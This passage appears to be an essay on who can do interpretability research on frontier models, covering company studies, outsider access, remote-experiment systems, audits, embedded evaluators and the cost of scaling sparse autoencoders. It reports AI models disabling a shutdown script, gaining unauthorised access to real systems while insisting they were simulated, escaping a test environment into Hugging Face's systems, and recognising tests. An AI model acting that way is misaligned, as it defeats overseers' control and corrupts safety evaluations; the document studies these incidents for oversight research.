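Google DeepMind's team could also read transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Anything the model learned at that stage should show up in them. The team found some awareness of being evaluated, and outbursts that they describe as frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading". Nobody outside the company could have found this, because outsiders lack the transcripts, but finding it required only reading text, not looking inside the network.

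Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026) depended even more on the company's own materials. The team started from versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through only pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They then used Gemini's own examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They left out all later training, including reinforcement learning. The resulting models did about as well as the finished ones on tests of refusals, cheating and ethical dilemmas, so reinforcement learning seems to have contributed little to these traits.

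The researchers had not expected this and warned that it might not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini. One reader suggested that Google was just bad at using reinforcement learning for safety. Either way, someone with only the final weights could not have run the experiment.

Other puzzles about frontier models can be solved without examining the model's internals. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which showed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They had avoided examining the internals because doing so takes a lot of resources on a model of this size.

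In 2026 Anthropic used interpretability to investigate incidents in which several Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real, and the investigators wanted to know whether it believed what it wrote.

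Anthropic applied two tools to the model's activations. One turns an activation into a paragraph in plain language, though the paragraph sometimes contains invented details. The other scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Together, the results were weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

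A much simpler experiment gave stronger evidence. The investigators showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. That points to biased reasoning, since the model could read the evidence correctly when it wasn't in the middle of the task. Anthropic says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them than interpreting activations. The experiment with fresh copies required the frontier model, but anyone with the transcripts and ordinary access to the model could have run it.

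### Whether it changed a decision

None of these cases shows interpretability delaying a release or clearly changing how a company trained a model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and judged it very likely one of the most trustworthy models yet. The company took the steering results as a reason to build more realistic tests and recommended making inspection of a model's internals a standard part of pre-release testing.

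Anthropic did change its tests. When it released Claude Haiku 4.5 soon afterwards, it left out the full results of an older set of misalignment scenarios. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its explanation that the model had often said it was being tested and had probably recognised other tests without saying so. Anyone could read the model's remarks, but the worry about unspoken recognition is closer to what Sonnet 4.5's internals had shown. Interpretability may therefore have helped with this decision, but it was probably not essential.

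Google DeepMind's finding about fine-tuning came with a plan to intervene at that stage of Gemini's training. In a follow-up, the company found that the obvious intervention, removing examples of bad behaviour from the fine-tuning data, often works surprisingly poorly, and it examined seven possible reasons. The traits it studied included a tendency to get the date wrong. These results help the team decide what to try next and could keep it from relying on a filter that doesn't work, but the team had not yet reported a change to a released Gemini model.

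After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tightened monitoring and set new rules for outside testers in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (published 31 August 2026) and related measures. It also assigned 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, and lifted a pause on external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Anthropic made these decisions before the investigation was finished, and so without its full results.

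The investigation led to new tests for the behaviours identified. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, although it never found a single root cause. These results came from experiments on training and behaviour. Proponents hope interpretability will matter most in audits before release, but the audits in this case had not revealed misalignment this severe.

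### Whether results from small models carry over

Google DeepMind's team doubts that useful discoveries are likely in toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, or models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. They argue that these models are so far from the frontier that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. They accept that great projects are possible with such models, but hold those projects to a higher standard. Research on neurons gives this view some support, since modern models seem to contradict the impression given by the single-layer model and GPT-2 XL.

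The tools have carried over better from small models to frontier ones. In *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) took the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts and added it to the activations as the model wrote. Google DeepMind reported that the most effective method on Sonnet 4.5 two years later used a direction from a single pair of prompts, which is the same basic technique on a vastly larger model. Sparse autoencoders also worked on frontier models, though Google DeepMind's team found them disappointing for detecting or changing a concept that researchers already had in mind.

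Findings first made in a company's model can also be reproduced in open ones. OpenAI reported in 2025 that training GPT-4o on narrowly bad material, such as incorrect advice, could make it misbehave much more widely, and traced this partly to features that represent a "misaligned persona". Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring models' internals, hosts a reproduction by Arditi and Chen in the open-weight models Qwen and Llama, so the effect wasn't peculiar to OpenAI's model.

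But exact numbers can change with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that all the sparsity figures in Goodfire's technical paper came from one model. It tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest.

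Whether large models are easier to interpret therefore depends on the researcher's task. It may be easier to work out what one neuron does in a large model, but explaining everything that happened on one token means accounting for about twenty times as many neurons. Nobody can tell from these 23 models how either trend continues in a frontier model, especially one with an unpublished design. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regretted that we have no idea whether Goodfire's techniques apply to such models, but thought it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to transfer directly.

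I would expect the same.

### Three months behind

Outside researchers are no longer limited to tiny models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In 2021, Olah had guessed a gap of one to three years.

Other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index of capabilities. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones. The difference matters because developers can tune a model to a public test, and a model that has caught up only on the tests may not have the behaviours that interest safety researchers. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*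 gives a range of 6–18 months. Companies also have unreleased models. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model, about as capable as the most capable Anthropic model involved.

Waiting a few months for open models to catch up matters little for general science. If models start to recognise tests once they reach a certain level of ability, open models will soon do so too, and anyone can then study how. Google DeepMind's team attributes part of the success of Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the steering work, to being among the first to study the inside of new models, where easy discoveries remain. But someone else would probably make most of those discoveries a few months later.

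A safety audit can't wait until outsiders can download a comparable model, because the company decides whether to release its own model before then. Results from a comparable model also might not carry over. Qwen might recognise honeypots as readily as Claude does but behave quite differently once steered. Because a safety audit is about one particular model, it has to be done on that model.

Even an up-to-date open-weight model would lack much of what the company studies used. Anthropic compared snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 from different points in its training. Google DeepMind needed a Gemini model that had only been pretrained, along with the data for the next stage of training. Open-weight models usually come with neither earlier snapshots nor training data. EleutherAI's Pythia models are one exception. Each comes with its training data and 154 checkpoints, enough to repeat much of the work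 on how induction heads form. But the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and dates from 2023.

Weights are also only part of the system that people use. A company surrounds its model with instructions, tools and filters, and only the company sees the full record of what happens. Google DeepMind included 50,000 anonymised user prompts in its fine-tuning study. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to cybersecurity, to look for further incidents.

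A company could share all of this without hiring the researchers. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts for METR's own investigation of the incidents, and to let Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension.

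## What access to a model means, and who has it

METR's agreement with Anthropic lets people outside the company see material that used to be reserved for employees. Agreements like this one count against the second of the six premises, that outsiders cannot get enough access to frontier models. How much they count against it depends on what the research requires. An account is enough to study a model's answers, but altering its activations requires a kind of access that companies have rarely given outsiders.

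### From text to training data

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts the access researchers use into five groups: sampling answers from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having information about how the developer built it. The table divides these slightly further and orders them roughly by how much they reveal.

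| Access | What it permits | Who has it for closed frontier models in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text output | Testing behaviour and reading whatever reasoning the model shows | Anyone with an account |
| Output probabilities | Seeing how close the model came to a different answer, and comparing two models token by token | Customers, if the company's interface returns them |
| Fine-tuning | Training a trait in or out and testing the result | Customers, if the company offers it |
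| Reading activations | Probes and sparse autoencoders | Company staff and a few invited outsiders |
| Changing activations | Steering and activation patching | Company staff, and possibly the same outsiders |
| Weights | Tracing circuits, editing stored facts, running any experiment unsupervised | Company staff |
| Training data and checkpoints | Finding out when and why a behaviour appeared | Company staff, who share selected material with a few evaluators |

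Anyone with the hardware can do everything described here with an open-weight model, except study its training data and checkpoints, which few developers release. With a closed model, most outsiders can do no more than fine-tune it, and many can't do that.

Outside researchers may not even see all the text a model produces. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had to negotiate to see the raw reasoning of some of OpenAI's models, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Companies also update and retire the models behind their interfaces. Bucknall and Trager therefore asked them to keep old versions available and tell researchers which model they are using, since a group that doesn't know which version it tested can't repeat its experiment.

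### Repeating a steering experiment

Suppose a university group wants to repeat Anthropic's honeypot experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model behaved worse when researchers steered it away from recognizing that it was being tested. The group has the experiment's 100 prompts and nothing else from the company.

With text output, the group can run the prompts and count how often the model takes the bad action and how often it writes that it is being tested. This reproduces the result for the unsteered model. The group could add a sentence to each prompt saying the situation is real, but the model might still treat it as a test, and its answers might not show whether it did.

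Output probabilities would let the group repeat the amplification test, which exaggerates the difference between a new model and an old one. If the old model gives the word "test" a score of 1 and the new one gives it 3, doubling the difference raises the score to 5. The group would calculate these scores for every possible next token, use them to choose a token, add it to the text and send the longer text back to both models. If the interface returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, the group would have to approximate.

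If the company let the group fine-tune the model and define the training penalty, the group could penalise every remark about being tested. But the model might learn only to stop making the remarks, and the group couldn't tell from outside whether it still recognised the tests.

If the group could read activations, it could use a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction v for awareness of tests, as Anthropic did. It could then measure how far the activations on each honeypot point along v. A high score would suggest that the model represents the situation as a test, but it wouldn't show that the representation affects the model's behavior.

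Training a sparse autoencoder would take far more data. If one layer of the model produces 8,000 numbers per token and each takes two bytes, a billion tokens of text yield 16 terabytes of activations. A company would be reluctant to send that much data to outside researchers, and a university group would have trouble storing it.

The experiment itself needs the ability to change activations. The group steers against v, counts the bad actions again, and repeats the run with random directions as a control.

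In this version of the experiment, the group could send the company two prompts, along with a layer number and a steering strength. The company's computers would calculate v, steer the model and return only text, so the group would never need to see v. The public briefly had something similar in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, although Anthropic chose the feature and the strength.

With the weights, the group could do all this on its own machines, and nobody could watch or stop it. To reproduce all of the original, it would also need the earlier snapshot of the model that Anthropic used to help choose some of its directions.

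So the central result requires only text output and a controlled way to alter one layer. That is much less access than having the weights, and less than Anthropic implied was necessary when it said in a 2023 footnote that such research requires developing the systems in-house.

### Structured access

The idea of letting outsiders experiment on a model they cannot copy is nearly as old as Anthropic. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observed that a trained model is both information, stored in a file that people can copy and study, and a tool they can use to write an essay or sort photographs. A developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file.

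Shevlane compares AI developers to laboratories that print DNA to order. Customers get the sequences they need for research, but the laboratory keeps the printer and screens each order in case someone is trying to make a weapon. An AI developer similarly needs controls on use (who may do what with the model) and controls on modification and reproduction, so that nobody can remove the use controls by retraining a copy. In an early example, OpenAI gave approved users access to GPT-3 through an interface and could set rules for what they built with it.

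Withholding part of the information works less well. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about what it would generate. Users either couldn't get any text out of it or found a substitute for the missing code online.

Shevlane gives interpretability as an example of research for which a developer could grant generous access. Academics could run tests on a private model without being given a copy, and learn in general terms how it works but not enough to rebuild it.

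Bucknall and Trager asked researchers what they would need from such an arrangement. They also surveyed published papers to see which kinds of access each had used. Some of the researchers they interviewed had dropped projects because they couldn't get a suitable model, particularly when studying behaviour that only the most capable systems show. Others could run their experiments but not interpret the results, because they didn't know enough about how the developer had trained the model. Interpretability was among the fields that needed the most access, often requiring researchers to both inspect and change a model's internals.

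As a remedy, Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API", an interface that would give trusted researchers more than the commercial one does. Its core features would be better information about each model, output probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. The core features don't include reading or changing activations. Bucknall and Trager thought that access to internals might become important if interpretability produced reliable, standard methods of evaluation, and their interviewees disagreed about how likely that was. If a company had adopted the core proposal in full, it would have greatly helped researchers who study behaviour, but the university group still couldn't have run its steering experiment.

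Companies have more reason to give outside researchers access to a model's internals once interpretability methods have been shown to work on frontier models, but outside researchers can't show this without that access.

### How a remote experiment runs

Researchers mostly at Northeastern University, including David Bau, have since built a system that gives this deeper access to open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts. NNsight is free software that researchers use to write their experiments. The National Deep Inference Fabric, or NDIF, is a service that keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs and runs the experiments people send.

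The researcher writes ordinary Python code on a laptop, using an outline of the model that has its layers but not its weights. NNsight records the steps as a graph without running them. The graph specifies where to read numbers from the model, what to calculate with them and where to put the results back. NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF, whose servers run the model on the researcher's prompt and carry out the extra steps at the right points in the computation. The servers send back to the laptop only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

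One of their examples is close to steering. The researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10 at the last token. This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes three lines of code. To steer with a direction v instead, the researcher would change the line that sets the neurons.

Many people can use the same copy of a model at once, because each graph contains only recognised operations and leaves the stored model unchanged. In tests on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using NDIF was also faster than loading the model on a university's own cluster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. Loading time on the cluster grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF had the models ready and added a roughly constant delay for communication.

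The US National Science Foundation funds the project, and most of the computing power comes from DeltaAI, an academic supercomputer. The foundation Open Philanthropy also supported several of the researchers. Because users share models that are already running, they don't have to set up and maintain their own machines.

NDIF cannot offer Claude or GPT because it must have a model's weights to run it, and the companies keep those secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say the obstacle is not technical. The server code is public, so a company could install it on its own computers and run outside researchers' experiments without ever releasing the weights. The company would need to limit what researchers can save, since someone allowed to save everything could copy much of the model piece by piece.

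Anthropic's staff already worked in a similar way in 2021. They used an internal system called Garçon to inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs whatever code a researcher writes, so users can't safely share one copy of a model, and each researcher needs a separate one. Studying a model remotely evidently doesn't prevent good interpretability research, though a company may have good reasons to trust its employees more than strangers.

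### Better models that nobody studied

If access were the main obstacle for outsiders, they should have moved to stronger models as soon as developers released them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues checked this with 184 papers from a review of interpretability research. For each paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% still used models that scored below 40%, although much better ones had become available for download, the best at the time being Llama 3.1 405B.

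They suspect that engineering and hardware explain much of the gap. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory at two bytes per parameter, so just holding it requires at least thirteen or fourteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The typical academic in the survey of computing power could use about four. Researchers also have to make their experimental code work with a model split across many machines.

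Another explanation is that some researchers didn't need a bigger model. Someone testing a new way to find circuits might reasonably choose GPT-2, because others have already mapped parts of it and can check the result. The 60.6% includes these researchers as well as those who couldn't study a better model, and we can't tell from the survey how many were in each group. The survey also ends in 2024, before the large open models of the past two years were released.

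Access was not the only barrier. If OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-4 in 2023, most university groups would have struggled to run it. This weakens the second premise as an argument for housing the research in companies and strengthens the third, which concerns engineering and money.

### Theft, misuse and trade secrets

Companies have reasons for keeping outsiders away from a model's internals, and they don't all apply to the same kinds of access.

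The risk of theft matters most for weights. Shevlane notes that someone who gives away information cannot take it back or control where it goes next, so a company that releases weights and later discovers a dangerous ability in the model cannot recall them. Running experiments remotely reduces this risk but does not remove it. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), people have used ordinary interfaces to extract training data, work out features of a model's design and train rival models on its answers. Activations carry more information than text, so releasing large amounts of them would presumably make copying easier. An interface that steers a model and returns only text adds much less risk.

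Misuse is a stronger objection to steering. A researcher who can suppress a model's awareness of tests could probably also suppress its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. But the company would see every experiment and could vet the researchers, block certain prompts, or end someone's access, none of which it could do with a downloaded model.

The case for trade secrets is strongest for training data and checkpoints. A rival could learn a lot from seeing what a company trained its model on, but rather little from seeing how often Claude deletes files when somebody steers it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Privacy is a further problem when records contain conversations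 with users.

None of these reasons is bad, but outsiders have to take the company's word for which of them led it to refuse access. Preventing theft and misuse benefits the public, while trade secrecy mainly benefits the company's shareholders, and a single refusal can do both. Shevlane argues that structured access need not give companies too much power, because they could hand decisions about access to another body, or governments could regulate those decisions.

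### How much access an audit needs

Auditors have argued about access more than interpretability researchers have, since audits are supposed to tell the public something about a particular model. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing a model only through its inputs and outputs is not enough. Auditors who can also use its weights and activations can search for failures more effectively, interpret what they find, and fine-tune the model to bring out behaviour it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see how the developer had built and tested the model, and thought that technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the risk of leaks low.

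Goyal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, tried to measure how much each extra degree of access helps. They trained small networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the model the auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large its own network was. Auditors with the least access received only the model's output. Greater access added the model's probabilities, then the activations of the layer nearest the output, then those of progressively earlier layers.

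They tried this on three tasks, and the answer differed each time.

To audit fairness, the auditor had to estimate the average difference in how a model treats two groups. More queries and a larger network improved the estimate more than seeing inside the model did, which makes sense because the estimate is of an average over outputs.

The next task was to catch a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A lender might do this to hide that its model turns down certain applicants. Access to internals was decisive for this task, and the early layers helped most, presumably because they still contain the details of the input. However, the method relies on genuine activations, and a developer willing to fake the answers might fake the activations too if it controls the interface.

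The third task, telling whether a language model was lying, is the closest to what people hope interpretability can do. It used four open-weight models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, and access to more layers mattered much less. More queries and a larger auditor helped modestly. On kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on, extra access sometimes failed to help, but a larger auditor still helped.

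Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can negotiate over access. A company that won't show its model's internals could offer more queries or computing power instead. That would suit a fairness audit but not our university group, which needs to change the model's activations and can't do that with text answers, however many it gets. The study also measured only how well particular small networks detect something. Better methods might get more out of the same access, and detecting a lie doesn't explain how the model produced it.

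Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which researchers looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team restricted to an ordinary interface did not. This supports Casper's view, though it's impossible to tell from one comparison whether the weights or the data made the difference. Another study they cite found that probes of a model's internals were only slightly better at detecting deception than methods that used its outputs.

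Audits have had much less access than any of this research recommends. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

### Outsiders inside OpenAI

The incidents of 2026 changed what companies were willing to offer. In September Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described their access as comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also made a similar promise in September. In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access.

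OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour; and Goodfire, the startup that produced the study of neurons in Qwen. Depending on the assessment, outsiders may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected checkpoints and relevant training data. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can sample answers from its checkpoints.

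Goodfire is the one assigned to interpretability. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, its researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

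Goodfire could have become part of OpenAI. During the summer, as OpenAI's staff tried to work out why its AI had caused security breaches, Altman and other leaders spoke with the startup several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that they discussed a purchase or a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire refused to sell because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

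Goodfire is less of an outsider than a university. Anthropic has backed it, and Goodfire says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of the people OpenAI gave access to therefore had the kind of background it might look for in an employee.

Critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved beforehand. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

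Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. OpenAI pays for the computing power, but Transluce accepts no other payment.

The Goodfire agreement is small, but it matters for the second premise because it shows that a company can let outsiders study the internals of its models without hiring them. However, OpenAI chose the outsiders and set the purpose, and none of the four organisations is a university group. Anthropic's 2023 footnote remains true in practice for almost everyone else, and in Claude's case this is because Anthropic restricts access. A company's refusal to share access supports doing the research in-house only if its reasons for refusing are good, and those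 reasons are weakest for the limited access that a steering experiment needs.

The premise was stronger in 2021. Anthropic's founders could not make Google or OpenAI open up their models. To study a frontier model from the inside, they could join a company that had one or build their own. An independent institute could have asked for access, but the companies began to offer it on this scale only after several alarming incidents and a great deal of public pressure. Without that pressure, an institute would probably have waited a long time.

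### Each company's researchers are outsiders too

Joining a company solves the access problem only for that company's models. A researcher at Anthropic can read and change Claude's activations but has no more right to look inside Gemini than a graduate student does. Anthropic's team could not check whether its steering result holds in Google's or OpenAI's models, and Google DeepMind's team could discuss the result but not repeat it on Claude.

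This limits what the companies can learn even about their own models. A behaviour that appears only in Claude is probably caused by something Anthropic did in training, while one that appears in every frontier model is probably caused by something the models share. Finding out which requires running the same experiment at several companies, and employees of one can't do that without an agreement. Such agreements may become more common. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to one, though a stress test need not involve looking at a model's internals.

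Researchers can compare open-weight models freely, and they have some shared tools for it, such as the sparse autoencoders that Goodfire released for two Llama models in 2025. Evaluators may soon be best placed to compare closed models. METR now has staff working with confidential material at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which no employee of either company can do.

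## Engineering, computing power and money

The third of the six premises is that companies supply the engineering and money this research needs and that other institutions cannot. Even with full access to Claude, an outside group would still need GPUs and people who know how to run hundreds of them at once. Research on sparse autoencoders is the best test of this premise. In 2023 an outside team and a company team published results on small models within weeks of each other. By the middle of 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which no outsider could do.

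### A penalty or a limit

Both teams in 2023 used the training objective described earlier, the copying error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the entries in the feature list f. The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features, which researchers call shrinkage. If only one feature is present and its true strength is 3, training minimizes (3 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the autoencoder finds the right feature but estimates its strength as 2.5.

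In the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Their autoencoder keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the copying error alone. If k is 2 and the entries are 5, 0.3, 2 and 0.1, it keeps the 5 and the 2 unchanged. The idea comes from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey.

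### From one GPU to GPT-4

The underlying method came from neuroscience. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it in the 1990s to model neurons in the visual cortex, and in 2021 Olshausen and three colleagues applied a version of it to language models. A 2022 Anthropic paper on superposition in toy networks renewed interest in the method. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge responded with an interim report on sparse autoencoders, and others outside the companies continued the work.

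*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) had five authors, who came from EleutherAI, MATS, Apollo Research and a small group in Bristol. They trained autoencoders on two of EleutherAI's Pythia models and compared the features with directions found by older statistical methods. The new features were much easier to describe in the early layers, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. The autoencoders also reconstructed the models' activations poorly. Replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, from 25 to 40.

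Even this project relied on companies for some of its resources. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions of the features, and GPT-3.5 tested them by predicting from each description when the feature would be active. The team used GPT-3.5, the weaker model, for the test because OpenAI's interface returned its output probabilities but not GPT-4's. OpenAI donated the credits, and the cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI the computing power.

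*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, followed a few weeks later and credits the outside work as independent. It used a single-layer model with 512 neurons, not one of the company's frontier models. But Anthropic's team had time to experiment and far more data. They first spent a long time trying to train models without superposition, but found that single neurons still had several meanings. They then turned to autoencoders, found that features became sharper with more data, and settled on 8 billion samples, compared with the 5 to 50 million the outside team had used.

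Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the work from the one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 followed within weeks.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | September 2023 | October 2023 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
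| Home | Nonprofits and a training programme | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Model | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | One-layer model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| Largest autoencoder | About 4,000 features on the smaller model | 131,072 features | 34 million features | 16 million features |
| Training data | 5–50 million activations | 8 billion activations | Amount set by a scaling law | 40 billion tokens |

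The companies added scale more than new ideas. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside researcher's notes, describes Anthropic's design as almost identical to one the researcher's own team had used eight months earlier, apart from a higher ratio of features to input width. The work still wasn't trivial, because nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model, and Anthropic's team had worried that it might not. A reader commented on *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024) that independent researchers could run some of the other experiments people wanted, but not the one on scaling.

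Making autoencoders larger also had poor returns at first, because a growing share of their features went unused. Anthropic's team counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the autoencoder with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest autoencoder was about eight times the size of the middle one but had just over four times as many live features, about 12 million compared with 2.7 million.

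OpenAI's team reduced dead features to 7% by starting training with each feature reading and writing in the same direction, and by adding a term to the loss that gives dead features something to learn. The second change increased computation by only about 10%. As a result, their autoencoder had more live features than Anthropic's, around 15 million, despite being half the size. A university group could have made the same discovery, because the experiments showing what each change contributed used GPT-2 small, which anyone can download. But only a group trying to train very large autoencoders would have had much reason to look for it.

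### The arithmetic

An autoencoder needs d weights to read each feature from activations of width d, and another d to write it back. With m features, it has about 2dm weights. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for reading and writing, which halves the total. The table compares an autoencoder roughly the size of theirs with one that has 16 million features. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations, so the width of 10,000 is an assumption.

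| | Small | Large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width, d | 512 | 10,000 |
| Features, m | 2,000 | 16 million |
| Weights, 2dm | 2 million | 320 billion |
| Memory for training, at 16 bytes a weight | 33 megabytes | 5.1 terabytes |
| Activations in the training data | 50 million | 40 billion |
| Storage for them, at 2 bytes a number | 51 gigabytes | 800 terabytes |
| Calculations, at 6 per weight per activation | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10²² |

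The 16 bytes hold the weight itself, its latest correction, and two running averages that the usual training method keeps. The large autoencoder has about 156,000 times as many weights as the small one and trains on 800 times as much data, so training it takes about 125 million times as much computation.

The small one is within reach of a student project. Cunningham and colleagues report that a training run took less than an hour on a single GPU. The large one needs at least 64 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the numbers, about sixteen times as many GPUs as a typical academic could use.

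One run costs less than those figures suggest. If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the run takes about 53,000 GPU-hours, or a little over four days on 512 GPUs. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $107,000. Running the language model over 40 billion tokens to produce the activations might add about $30,000 if the model uses 300 billion parameters on each token. A well-funded lab could pay for that, but would find it harder to pay for the failed runs and the dozens of smaller runs needed to choose the settings, and harder still to find people who could make the run work at all.

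Gao and colleagues explain why that is hard. A common way to train a very large network is to put different layers on different GPUs, but an autoencoder has only two layers, so they had to divide its features into 512 groups instead. The groups then have to exchange information at every step to find the k largest entries overall. Since nearly all entries are zero, most of the multiplications would be wasted, so the team wrote special code to skip them. They say that at the largest sizes a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs. On the assumptions above, that would raise the cost from about $100,000 to $1 million and the training time from four days to six weeks.

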